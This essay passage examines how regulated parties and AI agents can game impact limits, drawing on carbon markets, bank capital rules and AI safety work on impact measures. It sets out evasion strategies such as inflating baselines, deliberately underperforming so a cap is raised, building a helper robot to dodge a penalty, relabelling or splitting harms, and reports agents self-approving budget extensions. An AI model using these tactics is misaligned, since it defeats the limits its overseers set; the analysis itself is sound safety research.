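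Even if the totals balance, each plant could still earn more by making more waste, up to whatever limit its rules set. An impact allowance has the same problem. If a district subtracted 30 units from every farm's baseline to offset expected inflation, it might get total water use about right, but it would penalise the honest farms and leave the others with just as much reason to inflate their baselines.

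Calel (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, a comment on Schneider's article, argues that a correct baseline wouldn't have been enough either. Suppose a plant would emit 100 tonnes without a burner and 10 with one, and the owner's next best project would emit 5. The board that issues credits would prefer the plant not to exist, and may announce that it won't give the plant any credits. But once the plant is running, the board has to choose between 100 tonnes without credits and 10 tonnes with them. It would choose 10 and issue the credits, so an owner who foresees this builds the plant. Knowing the true baseline doesn't help the board if it can't commit to acting on it. Calel argues that even repeating the game wouldn't make the threat credible, since owners do best by always building. If he is right, a water district that would rather grant more water than see crops die has a similar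 weakness.

### When restraint tightens the limit

A baseline computed from past use also falls when the agent uses less. Suppose the district pays the farm a dollar for each unit it draws below its baseline, and keeps the 90/10 rule. If the agent saves one unit this week, it earns a dollar. But next week's baseline is lower by 0.1, the following week's by 0.09, the one after that by 0.081, and so on. These reductions add up to one unit, so later payments fall by a dollar in total, and an agent that values future payments as much as present ones gains nothing by saving water.

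Economists call this the ratchet effect. The standard example is a factory manager in a planned economy who beats the quota and gets a higher one the next year, and who therefore learns to hold back. Martin Weitzman set out the mathematics in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (1980). If the target moves by a fraction a of the gap between performance and target, and the agent discounts the future at a rate r per period, the share of the reward that survives is

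r / (r + a)

If a is 10% and r is 1% a week, this is 1/11, so the farm's dollar for saving water is worth about nine cents to the agent.

Under a cap, the ratchet makes agents use their full allowance. Suppose the district sets next week's cap at the amount the agent used this week. In a wet week, the agent would otherwise use 80 of its 100 units. But then the cap would fall to 80, and the next ordinary week would be worth 9,600 instead of 11,000. Wasting the other 20 units loses 200 but avoids that loss of 1,400, so even an agent that plans only one week ahead will waste the water.

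This matters for safety because an allowance is meant to encourage an agent to find ways of doing its job with less impact. If an agent found a way to grow the same crop with 250 units, a ratcheting limit would give it a reason not to use the method, or to use it and pump the rest anyway. Lowering the weight a weakens both the ratchet and the drift of the rolling baseline, but leaves the authority with an outdated figure for longer when the farm's needs really change.

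### Baselines proposed for AI agents

The mills and the chemical plants show that people will exploit such rules when the reward is large. Their managers could read the rules and work out what a higher baseline was worth, though some of them hesitated. These cases don't show whether a particular AI system would think of turning down a generator for five days, but the rolling baseline drifts upwards under any agent that uses its full allowance. The baselines in the AI safety literature mostly don't use averages of past behaviour, and they differ in how far the agent can move them after deployment.

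The simplest baseline is the starting state, such as the aquifer's level on the agent's first day. The agent can't change this baseline if the designer records it only once. But if the designer restarts the agent every Monday and records the level again, each new baseline includes the previous week's damage. An agent allowed to lower the aquifer by 100 units could then do so every week. Resetting the baseline this way makes it a rolling baseline that puts all its weight on the latest observation.

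The inaction baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. In principle, the agent can't affect this baseline either, because it excludes everything the agent does after deployment. But the baseline gets harder to estimate over time. After a year, the district would have to guess how a farm without the agent would have fared through a drought and a change of crop. If the district updates its model with data from the farm the agent has been running, the baseline will again depend on the agent's own draws.

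A third option, stepwise inaction, compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, starting from the world as the agent has already changed it. Each action therefore moves the baseline. Suppose the agent opens a valve at eight in the morning, and the impact measure covers only the next minute. The measure penalises the agent for the first minute of water. After that, doing nothing means leaving the valve open, so the rest of the day's flow counts as what would have happened anyway. The designer can prevent this by penalising the agent at eight o'clock for all the water that a model expects to flow because of the opened valve, but the accuracy of that penalty depends on the model's forecast.

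Designers accept this weakness because the inaction baseline has a different fault. If a pipe bursts and the agent saves the crop, the living crop counts as impact for as long as it lives, because it would have died without the agent. The agent can then lower its measured impact by letting the crop die after all, which researchers call offsetting. Under stepwise inaction, the rescued crop becomes part of the baseline, so the agent has no reason to undo the rescue. But an open valve becomes part of the baseline in the same way. It seems hard to design a baseline that includes an agent's good changes and excludes its bad ones without some judgement about which are which.

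### Baselines that are harder to move

One remedy is to take the baseline from something outside the agent's history. Schneider proposed an ambitious benchmark for HFC-23 that would set each plant's baseline by a common standard, and the EU's carbon market later adopted benchmarks to allocate most of its free permits to industry. A plant can't raise such a benchmark by running badly for a few months.

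The drawback is that a shared benchmark doesn't match each farm's ordinary use. Suppose three farms ordinarily need 170, 200 and 230 units, and the district gives each a baseline of 200. With an allowance of 100, the first farm can draw 130 units more than it ordinarily would, and the third only 70. If joining is voluntary, the first farm will be more eager to join than the third. Economists call this adverse selection, and it makes the scheme too generous even when the benchmark is right on average. The district could set the benchmark at 170 to be safe, but then the third farm could draw only 40 extra units, and its agent would have the strongest reason to look for another way around the limit.

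A baseline taken from the other participants has a further problem when many of them run the same software. Suppose each farm's baseline moves 10% of the way towards the average draw of all the other farms each week. No agent can raise its own baseline by itself. But if all the baselines start at 200 and every agent uses its full allowance, the average draw is always 100 above the baseline, and every baseline rises by 10 a week, as before.

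Another possibility is to measure at times the agent can neither predict nor detect. The mills knew which five days would count, and Lincoln's inflation cost it about $2,000 a day. If ISO New England had drawn the five days at random from a longer period, Lincoln would have had to keep its generator turned down for the whole period to be sure of the same baseline. The scheme would then have become unprofitable once the period exceeded about 190 working days, or 118 for Rumford. But five days scattered over nine months might include a breakdown or a holiday lull, and would describe an honest participant's mill less well than five ordinary days in a row. A larger sample would reduce that error.

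The authority could also use records from before anyone had heard of the scheme, which nobody can have inflated, but these go out of date. In late 2007 Lincoln began using a new, larger generator, which reduced the power it normally drew from the grid. According to Woodlock's summary of FERC's allegations, about 40% of the payments to Lincoln and Constellation came in December and January, after the change. Even with an honest baseline from the summer, the mill would have received payments for a reduction caused by a generator it was installing anyway.

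One variant of the rolling rule stops a capped agent's baseline from drifting upwards. The district grants no allowance in some weeks and updates the baseline only from those weeks. The agent may not draw more than its baseline in them, so the average can fall but never rise. However, the irrigation agent loses 11,000 in each of these weeks, and the ratchet is at full strength, because a farm that draws less than its baseline in a measurement week has a lower limit afterwards. A farm whose real needs have grown would have to make a request.

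The most direct way to estimate what would have happened without the agent is to observe places that don't have one. If the district picks some farms by lot to run without an agent, their average draw estimates the baseline and accounts for the weather. But the estimate is noisy. If similar farms differ by about 20 units in a typical week (one standard deviation), the average of four control farms has a standard error of 10, and reducing that to 5 takes sixteen farms. An error of 10 units can give an agent as much unearned room under its limit as the manipulations in the first section's table, although it is equally likely to reduce that room. The control farms also miss any benefits the agent brings. And the agent must not affect them, which is doubtful if they pump from the same aquifer.

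Where treatment was not randomly assigned, researchers can compare treated places with similar untreated ones. Forest-carbon projects sell credits for trees that loggers or farmers would supposedly have cut down, and have usually based that claim on past deforestation in an area chosen for comparison. West, Wunder and colleagues, in *Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation work for climate change mitigation* (2023), instead compared each of 26 project sites in six countries with a baseline built from similar forest that had no project. Most of the projects had not significantly reduced deforestation, and the rest had reduced it by much less than they claimed.

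This doesn't show that anyone inflated a baseline on purpose. Deforestation may have slowed across a whole region for reasons that a historical trend couldn't predict, and a developer with a choice of methods may pick a generous one in good faith. Matching is also imperfect, since two forests that look alike on a map can differ in how easily loggers can reach them. But a project can't raise a matched baseline by clearing more of its own trees.

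## Getting the cap set high or raised

Even with a perfect baseline, the water district still has to choose the cap. The baseline has a right answer, but the cap depends on how much harm to the aquifer the district will accept and how much a tighter limit would cost the farm. The farm knows far more about that cost than the district does, so the district will probably ask the farm for an estimate.

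Suppose the district judges that each extra unit of water does harm worth 60 on the farm's scale. It then sets the cap at 100, where one more unit is worth exactly 60 to the farm. If the agent claims that the first unit is worth 170 rather than 160, the district sets the cap at 110 by the same reasoning, and the agent gains 550 a week.

### Europe's first carbon market

The European Union had this problem with about 11,000 power plants and factories when it launched its Emissions Trading System in 2005. Each plant had to surrender one permit for every tonne of carbon dioxide it emitted, and plants could buy and sell permits. In the first phase, from 2005 to 2007, national governments proposed how many permits to issue, the European Commission reviewed their plans, and the plants received most of the permits free. The EU-wide cap was the sum of the national totals.

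Governments needed forecasts but had little data to base them on. *Over-Allocation or Abatement?* (Ellerman and Buchner, 2006) explains that nobody had previously had a reason to collect emissions figures for this set of plants. Governments gathered them in 2004, largely from what industries volunteered, and the rush left less time for checking than officials wanted. Companies knew that their permits would depend on the figures, so they had an incentive to resolve any uncertainty in favour of higher emissions. Ellerman and Buchner warn against exaggerating this, because officials compared the submissions with other records and companies had reason to object if a competitor inflated its claim.

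For the first sixteen months, traders knew the cap but could only guess at total emissions. According to Hintermann (2013), in *Market Power in Emission Permit Markets*, a permit cost more than €20 for much of that time and at one point more than €30. Then, on 25 April 2006, the Netherlands and the Czech Republic announced that their plants' emissions had been 7% and 15% below the permits issued to them. France and the Walloon region of Belgium reported similar surpluses, and Spain's shortage was smaller than expected. The price fell from €29.20 on Monday to €13.35 on Friday.

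The full figures showed that plants had received 2,088 million permits for 2005 and emitted 2,007 million tonnes, a surplus of about 4%. Counting permits that governments still held in reserve, the surplus was about 8%. (Hintermann's later table puts it at almost 13%, presumably because it counts a different set of permits.)

The permit price is the market's estimate of the cap's shadow price, which is the value to the companies under the cap of being allowed to emit one more tonne. The price stayed near €15 until September 2006 and approached zero towards the end of the phase. Companies couldn't carry unused permits over into 2008, so once it was clear that there would be enough for everyone, an extra permit was worth almost nothing.

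### Too many permits, or lower emissions?

The 4% surplus does not prove that the cap was too high. Ellerman and Buchner point out that a plant which cuts its emissions in order to sell permits also ends the year with a surplus. So does one that sells less steel than it expected. Nobody can check for over-allocation directly, because that would require knowing what plants would have emitted without the scheme.

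One proposed test of whether a cap binds uses the spread of permit surpluses and shortages among a country's plants. If the cap binds, plants that can cut emissions cheaply should have permits left over, while others run short and buy them. If almost no plant runs short, the cap probably isn't binding. For a country with an overall surplus, the test divides that surplus by the sum of the individual plants' surpluses. For a country with an overall shortage, it does the same with shortages and gives the result a minus sign.

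Lithuania scored almost exactly +1, because only three of its plants were short of permits. The United Kingdom scored −0.72. Germany, which received more permits than any other country, scored between 0.4 and 0.6. There is no natural threshold for over-allocation, but even at 0.6, the countries that issued 71% of the permits showed no sign of it. The rest had about 100 million more permits than they used, or 5% of the EU total. That is an upper estimate, because some of the surplus may reflect real cuts or unusual conditions in 2005.

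The test can mislead, because a mild winter or a recession could leave nearly every plant in a country with a surplus even if the cap was tight when the government set it. It also can't detect a cap that binds but requires only small cuts.

Another approach is to estimate what emissions would have been without the cap. Emissions in 2005 were 3.4% below the historical figures that industries had submitted, although the EU economy had grown by almost 6% since 2002. This suggests that plants cut their emissions, but the gap could also come from industries overstating their past emissions.

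Anderson and Di Maria (2011), in *Abatement and allocation in the pilot phase of the EU ETS*, used older industrial emissions data to estimate statistically how much each country would be expected to emit. Over the three-year pilot phase, they found about 280 million excess permits and 247 million tonnes of real emissions cuts. They also found that emissions in some places were about 73 million tonnes higher than expected, possibly because companies were unsure how governments would allocate later permits. Hintermann notes that companies had reason to expect an allocation based on their first-phase emissions, which would have rewarded them for not cutting. The EU had said it wouldn't do this, but second-phase permits did depend on 2005 emissions.

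These estimates are sensitive to method. An earlier draft, *Abatement and Allocation in the Pilot Phase of the EU ETS* (Anderson, Di Maria and Convery, 2009), put the cuts at 107 million tonnes and the increases at 119 million, which would mean that the scheme slightly raised emissions. The later figures supersede these. Excess permits appear in both versions, but such a large change between them shows how hard it is to tell afterwards whether a cap was too high.

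### Who gains from a higher cap

With many parties under one cap, each wants more room for itself, but some may prefer a lower total.

Hintermann studied the ten largest electricity companies in the scheme. A higher permit price raises the cost of burning coal and gas, which raises the price of all electricity, including power from nuclear plants and dams that need no permits. His central estimate is that an extra euro on the permit price adds €0.70 to the price of a megawatt-hour. The French company EDF generated 1,728 million megawatt-hours in the three years, emitted 174 million tonnes and received 166 million free permits. If it sold all its power at the market price, an extra euro on the permit price would have raised its revenue by about €1.2 billion and added €8 million to the cost of the permits it still had to buy.

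All ten companies would have gained from a higher permit price, although seven of them had to buy permits. Together they let 33.5 million permits expire unused. This is consistent with buying permits to push the price up, but they may also have been insuring themselves against a shortage. Hintermann finds insurance an unlikely explanation for some of them. In April 2007 the German company RWE held about 10% more permits than it needed for the rest of the phase, although even a simple forecast of its yearly output from public data had an average error of only about 2%. He still describes the evidence as inconclusive.

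An AI agent could have the same mixed interests if it competes with others under a common limit. If the district's farms all sell lettuce to the same town, an agent whose own allowance is secure would gain from a cut in everyone else's. So a district that is suspicious of requests for more water should also consider that warnings about the aquifer may be self-interested.

When a government hands out something valuable, companies have a reason to spend money on getting a larger share, which economists call rent-seeking. The United Kingdom's first-phase allocation offers an unusual chance to measure this, because the government drew up a provisional allocation from technical projections and then let companies appeal. Rode, an economist, compared the provisional and final allocations. Companies with financial connections to members of the House of Commons received more permits after the appeals,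 even when he controlled for their provisional allocation, and each additional connected member was associated with a significant increase. He estimates that the effort spent on influence cost society more than €100 million.

Well-connected companies may also have been better at preparing appeals, so their connections may not have caused the whole difference. The comparison covers only how the government divided the permits, so it doesn't show that lobbying raised the British total. Political geography seems to have mattered less, if at all. Melnick found that British plants in closely contested constituencies received more free permits on average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

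In theory, lobbying can also raise the total. *The effects of rent seeking over tradable pollution permits* (Hanley and MacKenzie, 2010) models companies that lobby over their shares and may also persuade the regulator to issue more permits. Additional permits lower the value of each permit, so companies have less reason to fight over them. Hanley and MacKenzie show that in some cases the saving in lobbying outweighs the harm from the extra emissions. The irrigation agent would likewise have nothing to lobby for if the cap were 160. But this ends the lobbying by giving up the limit, which is worthwhile only when the harm is small compared with the cost of the lobbying.

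### What the EU changed

In 2013 a single EU-wide cap, which falls every year on a schedule set in law, replaced the sum of the national caps, so governments could no longer favour their own industries by issuing more permits. The Commission had already limited the damage in the first phase by cutting 290 million permits from the three-year national plans. That is about 97 million a year, close to the possible over-allocation that Ellerman and Buchner found for 2005.

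Auctions became the main way of distributing permits at the same time, and electricity companies generally had to buy theirs. A company that has to pay the market price gains nothing by exaggerating its forecast. Industries exposed to foreign competition still receive free permits, mostly based on benchmarks, and lobbying continued. *New rules, new politics, same actors*, a working paper on the politics of the scheme, describes electricity generators as the winners in the first phase, when they received free permits and passed the permits' market value on to customers. In the third phase, energy-intensive industries won separate rules that kept their permits free, while most generators had to buy at auction.

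Better data did not prevent another surplus. By Hintermann's figures, it rose from 16 million permits in 2008 to 306 million in 2009, after the financial crisis reduced production, and reached almost 1.3 billion over the second phase. This required no manipulation, because the authorities had fixed the cap before the recession. The EU later added a market stability reserve, which since 2019 has withheld permits from auctions when the surplus is large and released them when it is small. A similar rule for a single farm would bring back the ratchet effect, but the problem is much weaker in the EU because a single company has very little effect on the total surplus.

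Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, reports that the scheme lowered EU emissions by 14–16% between 2005 and 2020, compared with no such policy. Eslahi, Creti and Sanin (2025), in *Mission Accomplished?*, found statistically significant reductions in power plant emissions in the second and third phases. They don't separate the effect of the reforms from the effects of higher prices or tighter targets, but the results are consistent with a cap that became more effective after its loose start.

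Legislators can still revise the schedule, so companies have a reason to press for changes. The last review made some free permits conditional for the first time, and the most polluting plants lose 20% of theirs if they don't meet the conditions. Carbon Market Watch (2026), a campaign group, argues that this is too weak and that every free permit should depend on investment in cleaner production.

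### Expecting a rescue

A party can also raise its limit by using up what it has and relying on the authority to provide more. The Hungarian economist János Kornai called this a soft budget constraint. He was writing about state-owned firms in socialist economies, which could lose money year after year because the state covered their losses with subsidies, tax relief or easy credit. Managers who expected this had little reason to economise and demanded more materials and investment than their firms could pay for.

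Suppose the irrigation agent has 1,000 units for a ten-week season instead of 100 a week. If the limit is firm, it does best by drawing 100 a week, worth 110,000 in total. It could instead draw the 160 it would like each week and run out during the seventh. The season is then worth 82,400 if the district refuses to help, or 128,000 if the district lets it continue at 160. Of these two plans, the agent should choose the second if it thinks the chance of an extension is above about 61%. Exceeding 100 a week by a smaller amount can be worthwhile even when an extension is less likely.

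The agent can also influence the odds that the district raises the cap. If the agent sows a crop that dies after one dry week, the district can't refuse without losing the field. Calel described the same weakness in the board that issues carbon credits. The agent doesn't have to lie, because the emergency is real by the seventh week.

An extension can be small enough to remove the incentive to overuse the allowance. If the district promises only 30 units a week once the allowance runs out, the fast plan is worth 95,450 even when the agent is certain of getting them, and no amount of overuse beats a steady 100 a week. But a farm hit by a real drought gets the same meagre help, unless the district can tell bad luck from bad planning. Recording each exception separately from the ordinary budget would at least show which farms keep needing one.

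### Whether AI agents ask for more

The little direct evidence on AI agents concerns budgets for computing power and money, and so far it looks quite different from the evidence on lobbying by electricity companies.

*Coding agents ignore their own budgets* (2026) reports an experiment by Ramp Labs, the research group of Ramp, a company that sells software for controlling business spending. The group gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 a series of programming tasks with a budget of 50,000 tokens each. (Tokens are the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes.) The agent saw a running count of the tokens it had used and a warning that it would fail the task if it exceeded the budget. The group then added a tool for requesting more tokens, which the agent never used in over 5,000 turns.

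Extra tokens would have been valuable to an agent about to run out, so the cap had a positive shadow price, yet no agent tried to raise it, even by an honest request. Ramp suggests that developers don't train models to track their own resource use. If that is the reason, different training could change the result.

Ramp next stopped the agent at the limit and made it choose between more budget and ending its work. The agent approved its own extension 97% of the time when the choice was phrased with approval as the default, and 79% of the time when only the phrasing was changed, to neutral wording. This isn't surprising, since refusing meant abandoning a task it had instructions to finish, but at these rates, self-approval is nearly useless as a control.

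The company then gave the decision to a separate model, which saw a summary of the work but had not done it. Ramp tested six models in this role on 100 stalled tasks, half of which would have succeeded with more budget. Approving scored 1 if the task went on to succeed and 0 if it failed, while refusing always scored ½, so a model should have approved whenever it thought success more likely than not. Accuracy ranged from 49% to 67%, where guessing would give 50%. Ramp says four of the models approved in almost every case, but this doesn't fit its own table, in which GPT-5.4 approved only 58% of the tasks it should have. When Ramp supplied the true probability of success, all six models chose correctly every time, so their errors came from judging the work poorly.

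Advice had a much larger effect. Ramp added a short recommendation from "a colleague", which was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. GPT-5.4 Mini was right 98% of the time with good advice and 6% with bad advice. Four of the other models showed gaps of 56 to 80 points, while Claude Opus 4.6 was less affected, at 64% and 52%. The experimenters wrote the advice, so no agent was trying to persuade the approvers. Still, an agent that wanted a higher cap could apparently get it from most of these approvers with a sentence or two, if it could show them the text.

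Ramp has a commercial interest in concluding that companies need external spending controls, and nobody has peer-reviewed the work. The zero for the request tool also comes from a single coding agent in a very simple setup.

Research agents have also left much of their budget unspent. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 two research questions from unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agents could check their spending at any time and were encouraged to use what remained. Both finished with more than half the money unspent, although their own automated reviewer was still rejecting their papers. As with Europe's spare permits, the surplus alone doesn't show that the limit was too generous. Kirgis and colleagues attribute it to the agents' poor sense of what they could do with the time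 and money left.

In a further run, GPT-5.6 Sol spent the same $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It isn't clear that this model was trying to get a bigger budget either, because the software around it restarted the work whenever it stopped early. It also had only a few hundred dollars left when it began writing the paper, which looks more like bad planning than an expectation of getting more money.

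### Changing the authority's options

All the methods so far involve a forecast, a plea or an emergency. Parties can also influence an authority's choice of rule by acquiring a new option, even one they never use, because the choice depends partly on what the authority expects them to do under each possible rule.

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets*, call this the "poisoned apple" effect. In their setup, Alice and Bob each choose an AI model to bargain for them, and a regulator picks the market rules to make the outcome as fair as possible. In one example with four AI models to choose from, Alice gets 0.49 and Bob gets 0.50 under the regulator's preferred rules, and fairness is at its maximum of 1.

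Alice then releases a fifth model. If the rules stayed the same, she would use it, and fairness would fall to 0.976. The regulator therefore switches to rules that give a fairness of 0.990. Neither party uses the new model under these rules, but the switch benefits Alice, who now gets 0.52 while Bob gets 0.46.

Shapira and colleagues calculated the effect of more than 50,000 such releases, using records of 13 language models playing bargaining, negotiation and persuasion games. Many releases helped one party and hurt the other. In up to about three in ten of those cases, the regulator changed the rules and nobody used the new model. This was more common when the regulator could ban one model. In bargaining games with a fairness goal, for example, the share rose from 25% to about 41%. A release had more ways to affect the outcome because the regulator might respond by both banning a different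 model and changing the rules. The effect eventually declined when the regulator could ban many models.

These are calculations about what perfectly informed players would do. No AI system in the study planned a release, and Shapira and colleagues don't claim that the effect has occurred in a real market. But the same reasoning applies to a cap. If the irrigation agent arranges the right to pump from a trout stream, which the district values more than the aquifer, the district may raise the groundwater cap to keep the farm away from the stream. A rule against false forecasts wouldn't prevent this, because the agent never pumps from the stream and everything it reports is true. The district would have to ask why the agent acquired the option, or disregard any options acquired after the cap was set when deciding whether to change it.

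### Loosening the limit until the agent performs

A designer who doesn't know the right cap could start with a very small one and raise it until the agent does its job well enough. Alex Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, recommends this and works out when it is safe. His main version uses a penalty that follows Armstrong and Levinstein's formula with 1/R in place of μ, so a larger R weakens the penalty and makes the agent bolder.

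Turner shows that the safe range, which Armstrong and Levinstein had worried about overshooting, can be wide. Suppose task scores run from 0 to 1, every catastrophic plan has at least ten times the impact of any reasonable one, and the best and worst reasonable plans differ by at least 0.3 in score. Then a catastrophic plan can't become the agent's best choice until R is at least three times the value at which a reasonable plan does. If the designer starts with R low enough and raises it in small steps, the agent will do something useful before it would choose a catastrophic plan. Turner suggests starting from an impact as small as that of making one paperclip.

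Turner's proof concerns an agent that picks the best plan under the current limit. If the agent also cares about later rounds, poor results become useful to it, because they make the designer raise the limit. Turner doesn't draw this conclusion, but it follows from the procedure.

Suppose the district starts the farm with a cap of 60 and adds 20 after every week in which the harvest is worth less than 9,000. An agent that does its best earns 7,800 in the first week and 9,600 in the second, and the cap then stays at 80. Over ten weeks it earns 94,200. An agent that keeps its harvest just below 9,000 from the second week through the fifth has a cap of 160 from the sixth week on. It gives up about 600 a week for those four weeks, then earns 3,200 more a week for the remaining five, and ends with almost 107,800.

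There is no good evidence that an AI agent has held back to obtain a larger impact allowance, but evaluators have responded to weak results by extending a limit. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, both research agents submitted drafts that their own reviewer had rated a "Weak Reject", along with a list of what they would do with more time. The researchers gave them another 24 hours to see the best the agents could do. Nothing suggests that the agents had held back to get the extension, and both had plenty of money left, but an agent that did hold back could have submitted the same drafts.

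The district's one clue in the farm example is that the agent draws only about 73 units of water a week to keep its harvest just below 9,000, even when its cap is 140. A rule against raising a cap that the agent isn't fully using would stop this, unless the agent dumps the water it doesn't need. A stronger safeguard is to compare the harvest with an independent estimate of what a farm can produce with 80 units. The district could also schedule every increase in advance, regardless of the harvest. The agent would then gain nothing by doing badly, but the district could no longer use the harvests to decide when to stop raising the cap.

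## Reclassifying harms and moving them outside the count

The farm's cap of 100 limits only the effects that count toward it. An agent that can't raise its cap may still gain by getting the same harm counted at a lower rate, or by doing harm that the district doesn't count.

When 20 units of fertiliser run off the farm in a week, each uses two units of the agent's allowance. That leaves only 60 units of allowance for water, and the week scores 7,800 on the agent's objective.

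### Four ways out of the count

The simplest method is to relabel the effect. Suppose the district charges only half a unit of allowance per unit of runoff caused by storms, because farmers can't control the weather. If the agent reports all 20 units of runoff as storm runoff, they use 10 units of allowance instead of 40. The agent can then draw 90 extra units of water, and the week is worth 10,350. The stream receives as much fertiliser as before, and the aquifer loses another 30 units. The label is false here, but the agent could make it true by spreading the fertiliser just before a forecast storm.

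An agent can also split an effect into pieces too small to count. Regulators often ignore small effects because measuring them costs more than it's worth. If the district ignores any single release of less than two units of runoff, the agent can water the field eleven times a week instead of once and release about 1.8 units each time. It then pays nothing for the runoff, and its week is worth 11,000. The district can stop this by adding up the week's releases before applying the threshold. In a simulation by Mohammadi, a running total worked where limits on single purchases failed. But if the threshold applies to each farm's weekly total, the owner may register every field as a separate farm to keep each total below it.

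Substitution replaces a counted harm with an uncounted one. In a week without runoff, the agent draws 100 extra units from the aquifer, and one more would be worth 60 to it. Suppose it can also pump from a pond that isn't on the district's list, at a cost of 20 a unit. It takes 40 units from the pond and gains 800, and all its reports are true. If a unit taken from the aquifer does 60 of harm and a unit taken from the pond does 100, the pumping does 4,000 of harm to the pond. The cap prevented only 3,600 of harm by keeping 60 units in the aquifer, so the district would have done better without a cap.

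Finally, the agent can have somebody else cause the harm. If a neighbour outside the scheme sells water from the same aquifer at 30 a unit, the agent buys 30 units and gains 450, while its own meter still reads 300. If the neighbour had an allowance too, the sale would only transfer allowance from one farm to the other. The pond and the neighbour are both worth using because they cost the agent less per unit than the shadow price of 60. A tighter cap raises that price, which makes such workarounds more attractive.

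The other party could also be a machine that the agent has built for the purpose.

### Armstrong's helper robot

Some impact measures count changes in what the agent is able to do, rather than changes in the world. The best known is attainable utility preservation, which Turner developed. The designer picks some goals other than the task, and the agent pays a penalty when an action changes how well it could pursue them:

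penalty = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Here Qᵢ(s, a) is the reward the agent could expect if it took action a in situation s and then pursued goal i as well as it could, and ∅ means doing nothing. Gaining power makes an agent better at many goals at once, so the penalty should discourage it.

Armstrong argues in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* that an agent can get around an impact penalty by building another agent. In his example, a robot called A moves around a grid, one square per turn. Its task is to get a blue button pressed, either by itself or by another robot. The only other goal in the penalty is pressing a red button. If A is d moves from the red button, it could earn γᵈ by going there, where γ is a number slightly below one that makes later rewards worth less. At the start, d is 8.

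Suppose the penalty applies whenever A could get to the red button sooner than it could have at the start. A has to stay at least eight moves away from it. The direct corridor to the blue button passes too close, and the detour takes 28 turns. But A can build a second robot from parts lying next to it. A assembles this helper, programs it to walk down the direct corridor without pressing the red button, and stays where it is. The helper reaches the blue button in nine turns. If each turn of delay reduces the reward's value by 5% and the assembly takes five turns, the reward is worth 0.49 to A, compared with 0.24 for the detour.

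On its way, the helper passes right next to the red button. A is still eight moves away, so its own ability to press the button hasn't changed, and it receives no penalty. A avoids the penalty only because it has given up control of the helper. If the helper took orders, A could get the red button pressed in a single turn by telling the helper to press it, and the penalty would apply.

A must also avoid a penalty while assembling the helper. It therefore programs the helper early, attaches the legs last, and has the helper wait until it's clear that A isn't heading for the red button. At each stage, A's best way of pressing that button is still to walk there itself. A commenter on the post described the general method as building a helper slightly worse than the agent at a penalised goal and then releasing it. Because the agent would do better by pursuing the goal itself, the helper doesn't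 increase the agent's measured ability.

The helper is still under one restriction. If it were going to press the red button, A could earn that reward just by waiting, and the penalty would rise as the helper got closer. So the limit on A's *power* to press the button has become a much weaker limit on the helper actually pressing it.

Even this restriction disappears under stepwise inaction, the baseline that compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. A programs the helper to wait two turns and then do whatever A wants. From then on, A does nothing. Because A's action always matches the baseline action, the penalty stays at zero whatever the helper does.

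### Replies and attempted repairs

Comparing forecasts several turns ahead might fix this, but Armstrong answers that A can program the helper to preserve A's abilities as long as A behaves as the forecast assumes, and to act freely otherwise. Armstrong corrected the first version of this program after a reader, Gurkenglas, found a flaw in it. The trick fails if the forecast assumes that A does nothing, because A's actual behavior then matches the forecast. But the penalty then works like the inaction baseline, and the helper can still walk down the corridor.

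The same reader asked whether the baseline could be the world as it was one turn earlier. Armstrong replied that this wouldn't prevent A from building a helper. Adding the helper's power to the penalty is more promising, but the designer would have to define what counts as a helper. Armstrong points out that a boulder rolling past the red button would work as well as a helper for some purposes, and it makes no sense to ask what a boulder could achieve if it tried.

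The commenter with the recipe suggested dropping the comparison with doing nothing, so that the agent is penalised for its ability itself. But he noted that the agent would then have an incentive to stop humans from becoming too good at the penalised goals. Turner thought the change might be decent if the agent could observe only part of the world. They also disagreed about responsibility. The commenter gave the example of a couple whose son breaks a vase. Who is to blame depends on the son's age and much else, and he expected a robust measure to need similar detail. Turner called responsibility a "red herring" and said that simple measures already worked in complex environments. That doesn't answer Armstrong unless the agents in those environments could build helpers.

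Two variants hold up in Armstrong's analysis, provided the baseline is the world in which the agent never acted. One penalises the agent for becoming *less* able. A helper can't hide that loss, but the penalty does nothing to stop the agent gaining power. The other counts changes in the world no matter who causes them, as Armstrong and Levinstein's list of air pressures and share prices does. This closes the loophole for the effects on the list, but it brings back the faults of the inaction baseline, such as the incentive to undo good deeds.

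Armstrong adds that the agent doesn't strictly need a helper. If A can lock its steering so that it can't turn while walking, it can go straight past the red button without ever being able to press it. His evidence is a toy world and a mathematical generalisation, and the agent knows exactly how the penalty works. This shows what such an agent could gain, but not whether a trained system would find this strategy.

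### Banks that set their own charge rates

Bank regulation provides much better data on what happens when the regulated party helps set the charge rate. A bank must fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses. The required amount is 8% of the loan multiplied by a risk weight, so a €100 loan needs €8 of capital at a weight of 100% and €4 at a weight of 50%. A bank with a fixed amount of capital can therefore lend more if its risk weights are lower.

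Under the international rules of 1988, nearly all loans to companies had a weight of 100%. From 2007, the Basel II rules let banks calculate the weight from their own estimate of the borrower's chance of defaulting within a year. Supervisors had to approve each bank's models first. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) studied how this worked in Germany between 2008 and 2012.

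The data come from the central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million. The 45 banks that adopted the new approach moved their loans over one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved the models. During the transition, they reported default estimates for loans they had moved and loans they had not, but only the estimates for the moved loans affected their capital requirements.

| | Average estimated default rate | Actual default rate |
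|---|---|---|
| Estimate sets the capital requirement | 1.76% | 2.59% |
| Estimate has no effect on capital | 2.62% | 2.17% |

The banks underestimated default rates where lower estimates reduced their capital requirements, and slightly overestimated them elsewhere. The two groups of loans might have had different kinds of borrower, so Behn and colleagues also compared estimates for the same company in the same year. Estimates that affected capital requirements were 22 to 29% lower than those that didn't. Using actual default rates would have raised the capital requirement on the unsecured part of the transferred loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

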